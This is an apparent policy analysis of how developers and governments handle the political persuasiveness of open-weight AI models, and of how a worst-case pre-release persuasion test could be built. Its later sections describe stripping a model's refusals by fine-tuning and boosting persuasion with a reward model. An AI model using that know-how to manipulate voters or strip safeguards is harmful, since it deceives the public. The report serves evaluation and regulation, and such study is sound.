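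xAI's method does suit open models in one respect, because the company reports the model's performance before adding safeguards, which is closer to what somebody with the weights could achieve. A test with human participants, also run without safeguards, would be much more informative.

### Anthropic, Meta and the main open developers

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists twelve developers that have published such policies, including Anthropic and Meta. When Mowshowitz objected to OpenAI's change in April 2025, he added that other labs' similar frameworks also left out persuasion, which would include Anthropic's and Meta's policies at the time. Anthropic has since published a separate framework for California and EU law, according to the GovAI review. That framework has to address manipulation because the EU's code of practice names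 it as a risk. Meta's policy matters more for open releases, since Anthropic keeps its most advanced models closed.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also includes harmful manipulation in its appendix of capability thresholds, so the category has spread beyond Google since 2025.

The most detailed manipulation rules come from companies that keep their best models closed. METR's list does not include Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, Tencent or Moonshot, which had the highest-ranked open model in early December 2026. The list cites an older version of Google DeepMind's framework, so it predates April 2026 and would not include a policy that one of these companies published later. A company can also test for persuasion without publishing a policy, but outsiders then have no stated rule against which to judge a release.

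### The rules compared

| Developer and rule | Persuasion threshold | What crossing it triggers | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 framework (since replaced) | Ratings from low to critical | A "high" model needs safeguards that bring it down to medium before release | Covered, with no separate rule |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | None | Nothing | No persuasion rule to apply |
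| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Harmful manipulation listed, but no tiers | No stated trigger | Not mentioned |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2026) | Exploratory, with no number | Safeguards, a safety case, internal review and stronger security | Covered for frontier models, with an exception to the security rule; Gemma not named |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI (2025) | Yellow and red lines | Controlled deployment at yellow, suspension at red | Yellow zone is hard to reconcile with publishing weights |
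| xAI (2026) | Harmful manipulation listed as a main risk | Nothing for Grok 4.20, which xAI judged not to pose significant risk | Tests measure the model before safeguards, which suits open weights |
| Anthropic and Meta | None in April 2025, according to Mowshowitz | Nothing at that time | Mainly relevant to Meta |
| Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot | Not on METR's list of published policies | No listed rule | All four publish weights |

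### Whether persuasion has held back a release

Google DeepMind and xAI published tests of Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.20, and each company cleared its model. Neither case involved a decision to publish weights. OpenAI delayed an open model, gpt-oss, but Petropoulos and colleagues attribute the delay to additional safety testing and do not mention persuasion. OpenAI had already stopped tracking persuasion by then.

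The closest case involved a closed model, the one behind OpenAI's deep research tool. In February 2025, OpenAI offered the tool in ChatGPT but did not give outside developers access to the model through its API. OpenAI was rethinking how to assess persuasion risk at the time, though it is not clear that this was the reason. It could not have limited access this way if it had published the model's weights.

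## What governments have asked for

The European Union has come closest to legally requiring developers to address persuasion before release. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks before putting a model on the EU market, and the EU's code of practice includes harmful manipulation in those risks. But the law presumes such risks only in models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and a much smaller model can persuade just as well. California and New York define catastrophic risk by deaths and property damage, which leaves persuasion out. China mainly regulates services offered to its own public, and the UK tests models but cannot block them.

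### Harmful manipulation as a systemic risk

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". This is a risk, specific to the most capable models, of significantly affecting the EU market through their reach or through harm to public safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. activeMind.legal's *Article 55* lists the main duties. A provider (usually the developer) must evaluate such a model with up-to-date methods, try to make it misbehave, and assess and mitigate the systemic risks.

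The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. The definition covers persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, and mentions harm to democratic processes.

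It is unclear how much election persuasion this covers. The covert assistant that Velez and colleagues tested seems to fit, because the code gives particular weight to long conversations and to influence that people cannot reasonably detect. A chatbot that openly gives voters accurate but one-sided reasons to reopen a hospital is a harder case, because the code does not define distortion. Companies are still working on this question. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting where the signatories' taskforce discussed how to identify scenarios of harmful manipulation.

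### What a provider must do before release

For each of the four risks, a signatory goes through these steps before it places a model on the market.

1. It describes scenarios in which the model could cause the harm.
2. It gathers outside evidence, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It compares the result with limits it has already set, leaving a safety margin.
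4. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.
5. It sends a report justifying its decision to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

The company may release the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. The AI Office receives the report, but the company does not need the office's approval first. These rules also apply to open models, because the Act treats a free download as placing a model on the market.

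Several parts of the code are stricter for open weights in practice. Safeguards must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, and the company must consider its release strategy when choosing them. Refusals that any downloader can train away would therefore do little to meet this requirement. The code's example safeguards include keeping the weights private at first and widening access gradually, much as Moonshot did for twelve days with Kimi K3.1 Pro. When testing the model, the company must try at least as hard to bring out the dangerous ability as likely misusers would. If the risk proves unacceptable after launch, the code's remedies include recalling the model, which is impossible once its weights are public.

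The code lets each company decide what level of manipulation is acceptable. But for the four listed risks, it requires companies to define measurable tiers of ability, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI signed the code, yet its public Frontier Governance Framework has no tiers for manipulation, and Google DeepMind's threshold has no published number. On a plain reading, neither company's public document meets the requirement. But the companies must give the AI Office unredacted versions, which may contain more.

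The code also has an exemption that could let small increases in persuasive ability accumulate. A company can skip outside evaluation for a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has passed the full assessment or was on the market before July 2025. The new model must score no higher than the reference model, but the company may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk. If each new model then served as the reference for the next, the baseline would move with every release, as in the earlier example of six models that each gained 0.8 points. The code calls for a wide margin for uncertainty, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

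### Open-source exemptions and signatories

*Article 53* of the EU's AI Act exempts providers of qualifying open-source models from writing technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

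This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a company cannot avoid assessing such a model for manipulation by publishing its weights under a permissive licence. Developers of less advanced models can use the exemption, but they have no duty to assess manipulation in the first place.

Signing the code is optional. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers manipulation. Amazon and Mistral publish leading open models, so the code reaches part of the open-weight market. Meta refused to sign, saying Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Euronews (2025). Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai are not on the list either.

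Companies that have not signed the code must still obey the Act if they place a model on the EU market, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they have to show compliance by other means. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names harmful manipulation among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, without limiting this to signatories. Companies that have not signed may therefore have little success arguing that the code's list of four risks does not bind them.

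### What the EU has been able to enforce since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order a company to reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, reports that the office can also restrict a model from the market and expects enforcement to begin with priorities such as safety and security. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

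The AI Office could use these powers to fine Mistral or order it to take down a download page, and that threat might make a company more careful before it publishes a model. But an order would not delete copies already downloaded to laptops in other countries. Staffing also limits the office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

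The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, hardly changed any of this. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that it took effect on 27 July 2026. It mainly postponed duties for "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) leaves the rules on systemic risk and the open-source exemption unchanged.

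The Omnibus does change two related provisions. The original Act let the Commission give a code of practice general validity across the EU through a further legal act. The Omnibus removes that power, so the Commission has lost its most direct way of extending the code to companies like Meta. The Omnibus also gives the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems built into very large online platforms. That could help the office deal with a manipulative chatbot on a social network, but not with the release of the chatbot's weights.

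The Act separately bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. The ban applies to models of any size, but it covers selling and using such systems, so it does not require developers to test how persuasive a general-purpose model is before publishing it.

### A small model below the compute threshold

The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, as the European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines. A common way to estimate this number is:

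training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A token is a word or part of a word in the training text. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 8 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 7.5 × 10²³

10²⁵ ÷ (7.5 × 10²³) ≈ 13

The model therefore used about one-thirteenth of the computing power set as the threshold. The table compares it with the larger model in the same family, using the persuasive effects from the second experiment in the *Science* study.

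| Model | Training operations | Position relative to the threshold | Persuasive effect | Effect with the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5 × 10²³ | 13 times below | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | about 4 times above | 7.6 | 9.8 |

With the reward model, the small model was more persuasive than Llama-3.1-405B without it, and as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. The presumption still covers Llama-3.1-405B but not the small model.

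Training compute affects persuasion too little for the threshold to be a good test of it. At the rate given earlier, 1.83 points per tenfold increase in compute, going from Llama-3.1-8B to the threshold, a 13-fold increase, would add about 2 points (1.83 × log₁₀(13)). The reward model added 3.1 points without increasing the persuading model's training compute.

Fine-tuning hardly affects the total either. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that people who modify a model take on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases, and the Commission's guidelines put the line at roughly a third of the original training compute. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. Suppose somebody fine-tunes it once on 9,000 persuasive conversations of 2,000 tokens each:

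6 × 8 billion × 18 million ≈ 8.6 × 10¹⁷

They could do this more than a quarter of a million times before reaching the line.

The same gap exists for newer models that fit on a laptop. A model with 27 billion parameters would reach 10²⁵ operations only after training on about 62 trillion tokens, four times as many as Llama-3.1-8B was trained on.

Most criticism of the threshold is that it covers too many models. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the people who led the drafting of the code wrote that they had expected the rules to cover only 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and suggested raising the threshold or adding measures of capability. As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold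 a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). A higher threshold would exempt companies whose models are no longer near the frontier, but it would leave small persuasive models even further below it. Measures of capability could help if they included persuasion.

### Whether the EU could designate the small model anyway

The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if the model falls below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The criteria in the annex reproduced by the Future of Life Institute include the number of parameters, the training data, the computing power, and whether the model handles text, images or other formats. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* also lists the number of users, the model's autonomy, how easily people can scale it up, and the tools it can use.

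Persuasion is not one of these criteria, though the Commission could treat a persuasion test as evidence of a model's capabilities. The definition of systemic risk is a harder problem, because the risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission could argue that Llama-3.1-8B meets this condition on persuasion alone, since it was as persuasive as GPT-4o. Meta seems to have the stronger case. It would reply that the model is far behind in general ability, that GPT-4o was not the most persuasive model in the study, and that the result depended on a reward model that Meta did not supply.

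The number of users would not decide the matter either, because people can download a model without registering with its developer. The Commission could in theory act on a small persuasive model, but it probably would not without strong evidence of harm, which would usually emerge only after the weights were public.

### Federal policy in the United States

The US government has considered restricting open weights and decided against it. In July 2024 the Commerce Department published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report that President Biden had requested by executive order. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government monitor the marginal risk of open models and prepare to act if the evidence changed. The report covered disinformation as well as weapons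 and cyberattacks, so a persuasion test could have been part of the monitoring it proposed. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, from July 2025, is more favourable to open models. It describes them as valuable to startups, researchers and American influence abroad, and leaves the release decision "fundamentally up to the developer". It asks for federal testing of national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and tells the government's standards institute to remove references to misinformation from its guidance on AI risk. It also calls for tests of whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions, but these would not measure how many people a model convinces.

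An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare described the overall result as a licensing system in practice. Officials could force the withdrawal because Anthropic ran the models itself. With an open model, they could act only in the weeks before publication. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes persuasion.

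The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, due by 31 January 2027, could require them to test for persuasion, but the accord would still not cover much of the open-weight market. Neither Amazon, which released the highest-ranked American open model on 1 December, nor the Chinese developers are among the six companies.

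### State laws and the proposed federal ban

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on each new frontier model when they deploy it. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It defines deployment to include letting others modify or copy a model, so it applies to open weights.

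Persuasion is not part of its definition of catastrophic risk. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few specified things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to a crime such as murder, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
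- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The item in California's rules closest to manipulation is theft by deception. It could cover a model that tricked people into handing over a billion dollars, but not one that persuaded them to vote for a candidate. OpenAI's 2026 framework therefore includes manipulation because of the EU's rules, not California's.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, does not prohibit releasing a model because it could sway voters. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", but it defined that harm by deaths, injuries and economic damage, which would not have covered a changed election result. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's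 law.

American lawmakers may have practical reasons to leave persuasion out. Deaths and property damage are easier to define than persuasion, and a legal limit on persuasion would raise the First Amendment problem discussed earlier. A legislature could still add persuasion to the list these transparency rules cover, since the rules mostly require companies to publish their methods and do not forbid a release.

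The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further by outlawing superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pausing advanced AI development. Any model persuasive enough to have one of those traits would be illegal, whether its weights were open or closed. The bill has not become law.

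### China

China's main rules govern the content that chatbots produce for the Chinese public. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, forbid content that endangers national security or undermines the state. They require a security assessment for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". That phrase is closer to political persuasion than anything in the American laws, but it refers to a service's potential to influence the public, not its measured effect on opinion. A 2024 technical standard calls for providers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions and check that the models refuse prohibited ones. A model could pass by avoiding forbidden subjects and still be highly persuasive about a foreign election.

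The measures exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company such as Moonshot must follow them for its own Chinese chatbot, but they don't limit how persuasive a model can be when the company publishes its weights for people elsewhere. Anyone who uses those weights to build a public service in China becomes responsible for that service.

Chinese officials recognise the danger. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024, mentions the use of AI in "cognitive warfare", including fake news and social media bots that shape public opinion. But the framework is guidance, not law, and government policy otherwise encourages open-source AI. The yellow and red lines for persuasion that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI proposed are not law either.

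### The United Kingdom

The UK has more expertise in measuring persuasion than most governments, because researchers at its AI Security Institute helped run the *Science* study. But the institute is not a regulator. The drafters of the EU code praised its recruitment of technical experts but noted that it "does not even have regulation to enforce". The institute tests unreleased models with their developers' agreement and cannot stop a release based on the results.

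Once a model's weights are public, the institute needs nobody's permission to download it, remove its refusals and measure how well it persuades British voters. The results could inform the developer's next release, but to affect the current one, the institute would need access before publication, which the developer can refuse.

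## How a persuasion test before release could work

A good test would cover both the version of a model that the developer plans to publish and the most persuasive version that a capable outsider could make from it. OpenAI ran this kind of test on gpt-oss in 2025, but only for biology and cybersecurity. Most of the method would work for persuasion too, although the final measurement needs thousands of human participants because AI models are poor substitutes for human listeners. That measurement would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, which a company that trains large models can afford. Deciding what score should stop a release is harder. Comparing a new model with existing open ones looks like the most workable approach, but developers could evade every threshold considered here.

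### Why testing the published version is not enough

Testing a closed model with its refusals, filters and monitoring in place gives a fair estimate of its risk, but people who download an open model can remove all three. The UK AI Security Institute points out that auditors who only send a model questions and read its answers cannot assess the risks of modifying it. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

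Testing the published version of a model can be misleading, as results for gpt-oss show. One of OpenAI's biology tests asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The published model scored zero because it refused to answer, but a version that OpenAI had trained further beat the company's baseline for human experts.

Refusals hide less of a model's ability in persuasion than in other areas, because most models will argue for a political position when asked. In the first experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, the chatbots agreed to the task in every conversation. An outsider would therefore make a model more persuasive mostly through better instructions, tools and training. These gains can be large, as they were when the reward model was used with Llama-3.1-8B.

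Few developers of open models test altered versions. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four evaluation approaches for open models and reviews 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. The American company Thinking Machines Lab did more than most when it released Inkling in July 2026. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the tests of everyday use, which included long conversations with outside testers, but mentions versions with suppressed refusals only for weapons and cyberattacks. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company accepts that refusals are not a durable safeguard for open weights. The same is true of a model's tendency to avoid manipulating people.

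### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible before releasing it. The researchers imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars for computing, but who could not train such a model from scratch. The study had four main steps.

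1. They removed the refusals by rewarding the model, during further training, for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model's general ability survived.
2. They trained the model on the dangerous subject. For biology they used specialist questions and a web browser, and for cybersecurity they used 264 hacking puzzles.
3. They tried other ways to raise its scores, such as having it propose several actions and pick the best.
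4. They compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below its "high" risk level. In biology they also compared it with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The altered model did worse than o3 on almost all of OpenAI's own tests. It generally beat the other open models at biology, though often by a small margin. The hacking training barely helped. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded that the model had not reached the "high" level in either area. These findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

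When Wallace and colleagues compared their model with three other open models, they altered only their own, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with the others. They also left out AI self-improvement, the third risk OpenAI tracks, because no model was close to the "high" level. OpenAI had by then removed persuasion from its list.

### Adapting the method to persuasion

Removing refusals works the same way for persuasion, but training the model for the task is harder. A computer can check the answer to a hacking puzzle immediately, but only people can show whether an argument changes minds. The best available substitute for an automatic check is a persuasion reward model like the one Hackenburg and colleagues built. Collecting the 56,283 conversations used to train it would cost about $135,000 at the $2.39 per conversation that Chen, Kalla and colleagues paid through Prolific.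 OpenAI's imagined attacker could easily afford this.

A tester who followed the gpt-oss study would use the reward model both to train the persuading model and to choose between its replies. The persuading model might learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so that its replies scored well without changing anyone's mind. The tester should therefore try both methods on people.

A method that does little for one risk can work well for another. Picking the best of several proposed actions improved hacking only slightly, but picking the best of several replies worked well for persuasion. Fine-tuning on successful examples failed in both cases. The best instructions also vary by model. In the *Benchmarking* study, telling GPT-4.1 to concentrate on facts reduced its persuasive effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4 was about equally persuasive with or without that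 instruction. A tester who used only the fact-based instruction would have underestimated how persuasive GPT-4.1 can be.

A worst-case test for persuasion could therefore work as follows.

1. Remove the model's refusals and check that it will argue for any assigned position.
2. Try several sets of instructions, with and without a search engine.
3. Use a reward model to select replies, and separately to train the model further.
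4. Screen the resulting versions cheaply with simulated listeners.
5. Test the published version and the two or three strongest altered ones on people, alongside an existing open model altered in the same ways.
6. Question the participants again a month later.

The fifth step should cover several issues and more than one country. It should also record behaviour, such as signing a petition, because people may report a change of opinion without acting on it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures both attitudes and behaviour across different subjects and places.

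### Simulated listeners and real ones

A developer can run thousands of persuasive conversations between AI models overnight, but the result depends heavily on how the simulation is set up. For *A Thousand Faces*, Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou (2026) created 1,000 fictional people whose experiences explain their opinions. For example, two might find camping exhausting, one because a tent leaked and the other because they had to do all the driving and cooking. Offering a better tent should persuade only the first.

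The table gives the success rate of one persuasion method on this benchmark and three others. The method repeatedly estimates the listener's position and adjusts its arguments. A DeepSeek model wrote the persuasive messages every time, but the model playing the listener varied. A separate copy of the listener model judged whether the persuasion had succeeded, so the judge varied too.

| Model playing the listener and the judge | CToMPersu | DailyPersuasion | INSPIRED | A Thousand Faces |
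|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 92% | 89% | 100% | 37% |
| GPT-5 nano | 89% | 89% | 82% | 49% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81% | 86% | 88% | 10% |

With DeepSeek as the listener, the method succeeded 37% of the time on one benchmark and 100% on another. The scoring rules probably explain some of this gap, since *A Thousand Faces* counts only explicit acceptance with no remaining conditions. But even on that benchmark, changing the model that played the listener and judged the result moved the success rate from 10% to 49%. A developer could pass or fail almost any fixed limit by choosing the right benchmark and listener model.

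The simulations may still help compare versions of a system. Zhuang and colleagues tested three persuasion methods on their benchmark, and the methods ranked in the same order with every listener. They had three graduate students rate 400 of the dialogues for how well the listeners' personal reasons came through, but they did not test whether the arguments would persuade real people.

Direct comparisons with people suggest that models are poor stand-ins for them. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. The study collected 3,016 pairs of replies, one that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not, and asked eight models to play the original posters and judge each reply. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.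 Judging from their error rates, GLM-4.7 accepted about a third of the replies, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about four-fifths. The models also agreed with each other more than with people, so averaging several of them would not remove the error. They gave emotional appeals too little weight, so a simulated test could underrate a model that persuades by frightening people.

Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, repeated a survey experiment with simulated respondents. The models reproduced the direction of several human effects but did not reliably match their size, which a release decision would depend on. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes several ways to validate simulations. The most relevant here is checking whether simulated and real effects correlate, because a simulated public can match average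 opinion in a survey and still respond to arguments differently from real people. Until simulations pass that check for political conversations, they are suitable for choosing which versions to test on people, but not for clearing a model for release.

### How many people a trial needs

The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of finding one when none exists. For two groups of equal size, the formula is:

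people per group ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation)² ÷ (difference to detect)²

The standard deviation measures how much people's ratings vary. The number 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% requirement and 0.84 from the 80% requirement. The table assumes a standard deviation of 20 points on the 0 to 100 scale and a cost of $2.39 per participant.

| Difference to detect | People per group | Cost of two groups |
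|---|---|---|
| 3 points | about 700 | $3,300 |
| 1 point | about 6,300 | $30,000 |
| 0.8 points | about 9,800 | $47,000 |

Detecting a difference one-third as large takes nine times as many people, because the formula squares the difference. Asking people's opinions beforehand and adjusting for them cuts the required sample roughly in half if first and final ratings have a correlation of 0.7. Yes-or-no questions need far more people. When opinion is evenly split, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so detecting a one-point change in stated votes would take about 39,000 people per group without that adjustment.

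The *Benchmarking* study shows how quickly a large sample gets used up. Its first experiment had 12,988 participants, but the researchers divided them between two issues, four models and other conditions. On immigration, Claude Sonnet 4 raised support by 22.4 percentage points and Grok 4 by 18.8, with standard errors of 1.4 and 1.3. If the two estimates were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.4² + 1.3²), or about 1.9 points, which makes the 3.6-point gap only borderline significant. (The true error is probably a little smaller, because both models shared a control group.)

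A small trial would also make it easy to clear a dangerous model. With 200 people per group and the same 20-point standard deviation, it would miss a true 3-point improvement about two-thirds of the time, and the developer could report that it had found no significant difference. A better rule is to clear a model only if the whole margin of error lies below the line, which would give developers a reason to recruit more people.

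### Cost, delay and ethics

Suppose the final trial has six groups of 6,300 people: a control group, the published version, two altered versions, and an older open model altered in the same two ways. It would need 37,800 participants and cost about $90,000, or $225,000 including the conversations for the reward model, plus staff and computing. The number of available participants may be a tighter limit than money. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the US, so one trial would need roughly a third of them, and several developers testing at once would have to keep using the same people.

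Speed matters too, because a slow test can be out of date when it ends. *Benchmarking* began its first experiment in August 2025. Companies released a new generation of models shortly afterward, and *Benchmarking* ran a second experiment that November. Companies may also resist a long test. When METR (2025) reviewed the gpt-oss study, OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it adopted 9 of METR's 17. A well-prepared trial might fit in that time, but a follow-up a month later would not. The developer could release the weights before the follow-up if the immediate effect was clearly below the line, and wait if it was close to the line.

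The test also raises ethical problems, because it deliberately changes people's political opinions and some of the change lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues had approval from review bodies at Oxford, MIT and the UK AI Security Institute, obtained participants' consent and debriefed them afterwards. A release test should do the same and correct any false claims the model made. It should avoid live elections where possible, and assign equal numbers of people to each side of an issue so that the trial does not favour one.

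A less familiar problem is that the tester has to build a stronger persuader than the model it is testing. Wallace and colleagues faced a similar problem in biology and cybersecurity, and they published only an outline of their method and kept the altered weights private. A developer testing persuasion might also run a popular chatbot, where an insider could deploy the stronger version. An independent body could reduce this risk by holding the reward model and running the same test for every developer. Scores would then be easier to compare, and small companies would not have to collect their own training conversations. But thieves would have good reason to try to steal the reward model from that body.

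### Five possible lines

The next table applies five possible cutoffs to open models with published results. Most results come from the *Science* study, because few researchers have measured how newer open models affect people's political opinions.

| Line | Open models it would have stopped |
|---|---|
| An effect of 8.6 points, the level of the August 2024 GPT-4o | Qwen1.5-72B-chat, narrowly; Llama-3.1-405B in one experiment out of two; Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B with the reward model |
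| Parity with the best closed model | None in the *Science* study, even with the reward model |
| More than 1 point above the best earlier open model | Llama-3.1-405B, but only if the tester alters it and leaves the older model unaltered |
| A lower cost per persuaded voter than video advertising | Unknown, because the available estimate is for a closed model |
| Fewer than 80% of claims accurate | Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B, but not Alibaba's two chat models |

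A fixed effect size is the simplest threshold, but this one is already out of date. By spring 2025, Llama-3.1-8B, which can run on a laptop, had exceeded it with help from the reward model. Enforcing it now would probably stop most serious open releases, while a 10-point threshold would have stopped none of the open models in the study.

A fixed number also means little unless every developer uses the same test. Claude Sonnet 4 moved 22.4% of people on immigration but only 15.9% on the minimum wage. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no average difference between AI and human persuaders, but about three-quarters of the variation in results reflected real differences between studies. A developer could lower its model's score by choosing issues on which people have firm opinions or by giving the control group good arguments to read.

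If open models could be released only when they were no more persuasive than the best closed model, closed developers would set the limit, since each more persuasive closed model would raise it. This limit would also have allowed the release of DeepSeek V3.2, which had about two-thirds of Claude Sonnet 5's effect in the basic income test. A company that makes both kinds of model could raise the limit by releasing a stronger closed model first, or by giving the closed model better instructions during the comparison. The limit also does not account for the extra control that owners keep over closed models.

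Measuring improvement over existing open models is close to the standard that OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab used for other risks, and its problems are the easiest to fix. Unaltered, Llama-3.1-405B scored 8.7 points, the same as the older Qwen1.5-72B-chat. In a later experiment it scored 9.8 with the reward model, which would put it over the line if Qwen didn't get the same help, so the tester has to alter both models. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of slightly better models could eventually reach dangerous levels, which a fixed baseline like the one described earlier would prevent. Someone other than the developer should choose the older model, because the developer could pick an unusually persuasive one that hardly anyone uses. The line would also be strict, because the margin of error is about 0.7 points with 6,300 people per group, and only a model with a measured improvement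 below 0.3 points would clearly pass.

Cost per persuaded voter is closest to what a campaign cares about, but it depends more on assumptions than on the model. At $2.64 per conversation, a chatbot would beat a video advertisement's estimated $100 per persuaded voter if it lastingly changed the minds of 2.6% of people (2.64 ÷ 100). If the advertisement costs $7 per persuaded voter, as the median expert's answer implies, the chatbot would have to persuade 38%. A release threshold based on the $100 estimate might stop nearly every good chatbot, while one based on $7 would probably stop none. A developer could also make its model look expensive by recruiting participants inefficiently.

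A minimum accuracy requirement would have stopped the two Llama models but not Qwen1.5-72B-chat, which was more persuasive than most of the other open models. The researchers' generic training may have made the Llama models less accurate than Meta's own versions. The basic problem with applying this requirement to open weights is that anyone can tell a downloaded model to lie. A test without that instruction would cover only honest use, while a test with it may fail a capable model for following instructions well. A developer could also train its model to avoid checkable statements. Hackenburg and colleagues left conversations with no factual claims out of their accuracy scores, so a vague model could pass on the few claims it made. Accuracy scores are worth publishing, but they are a poor reason on their own to stop or allow an open release.

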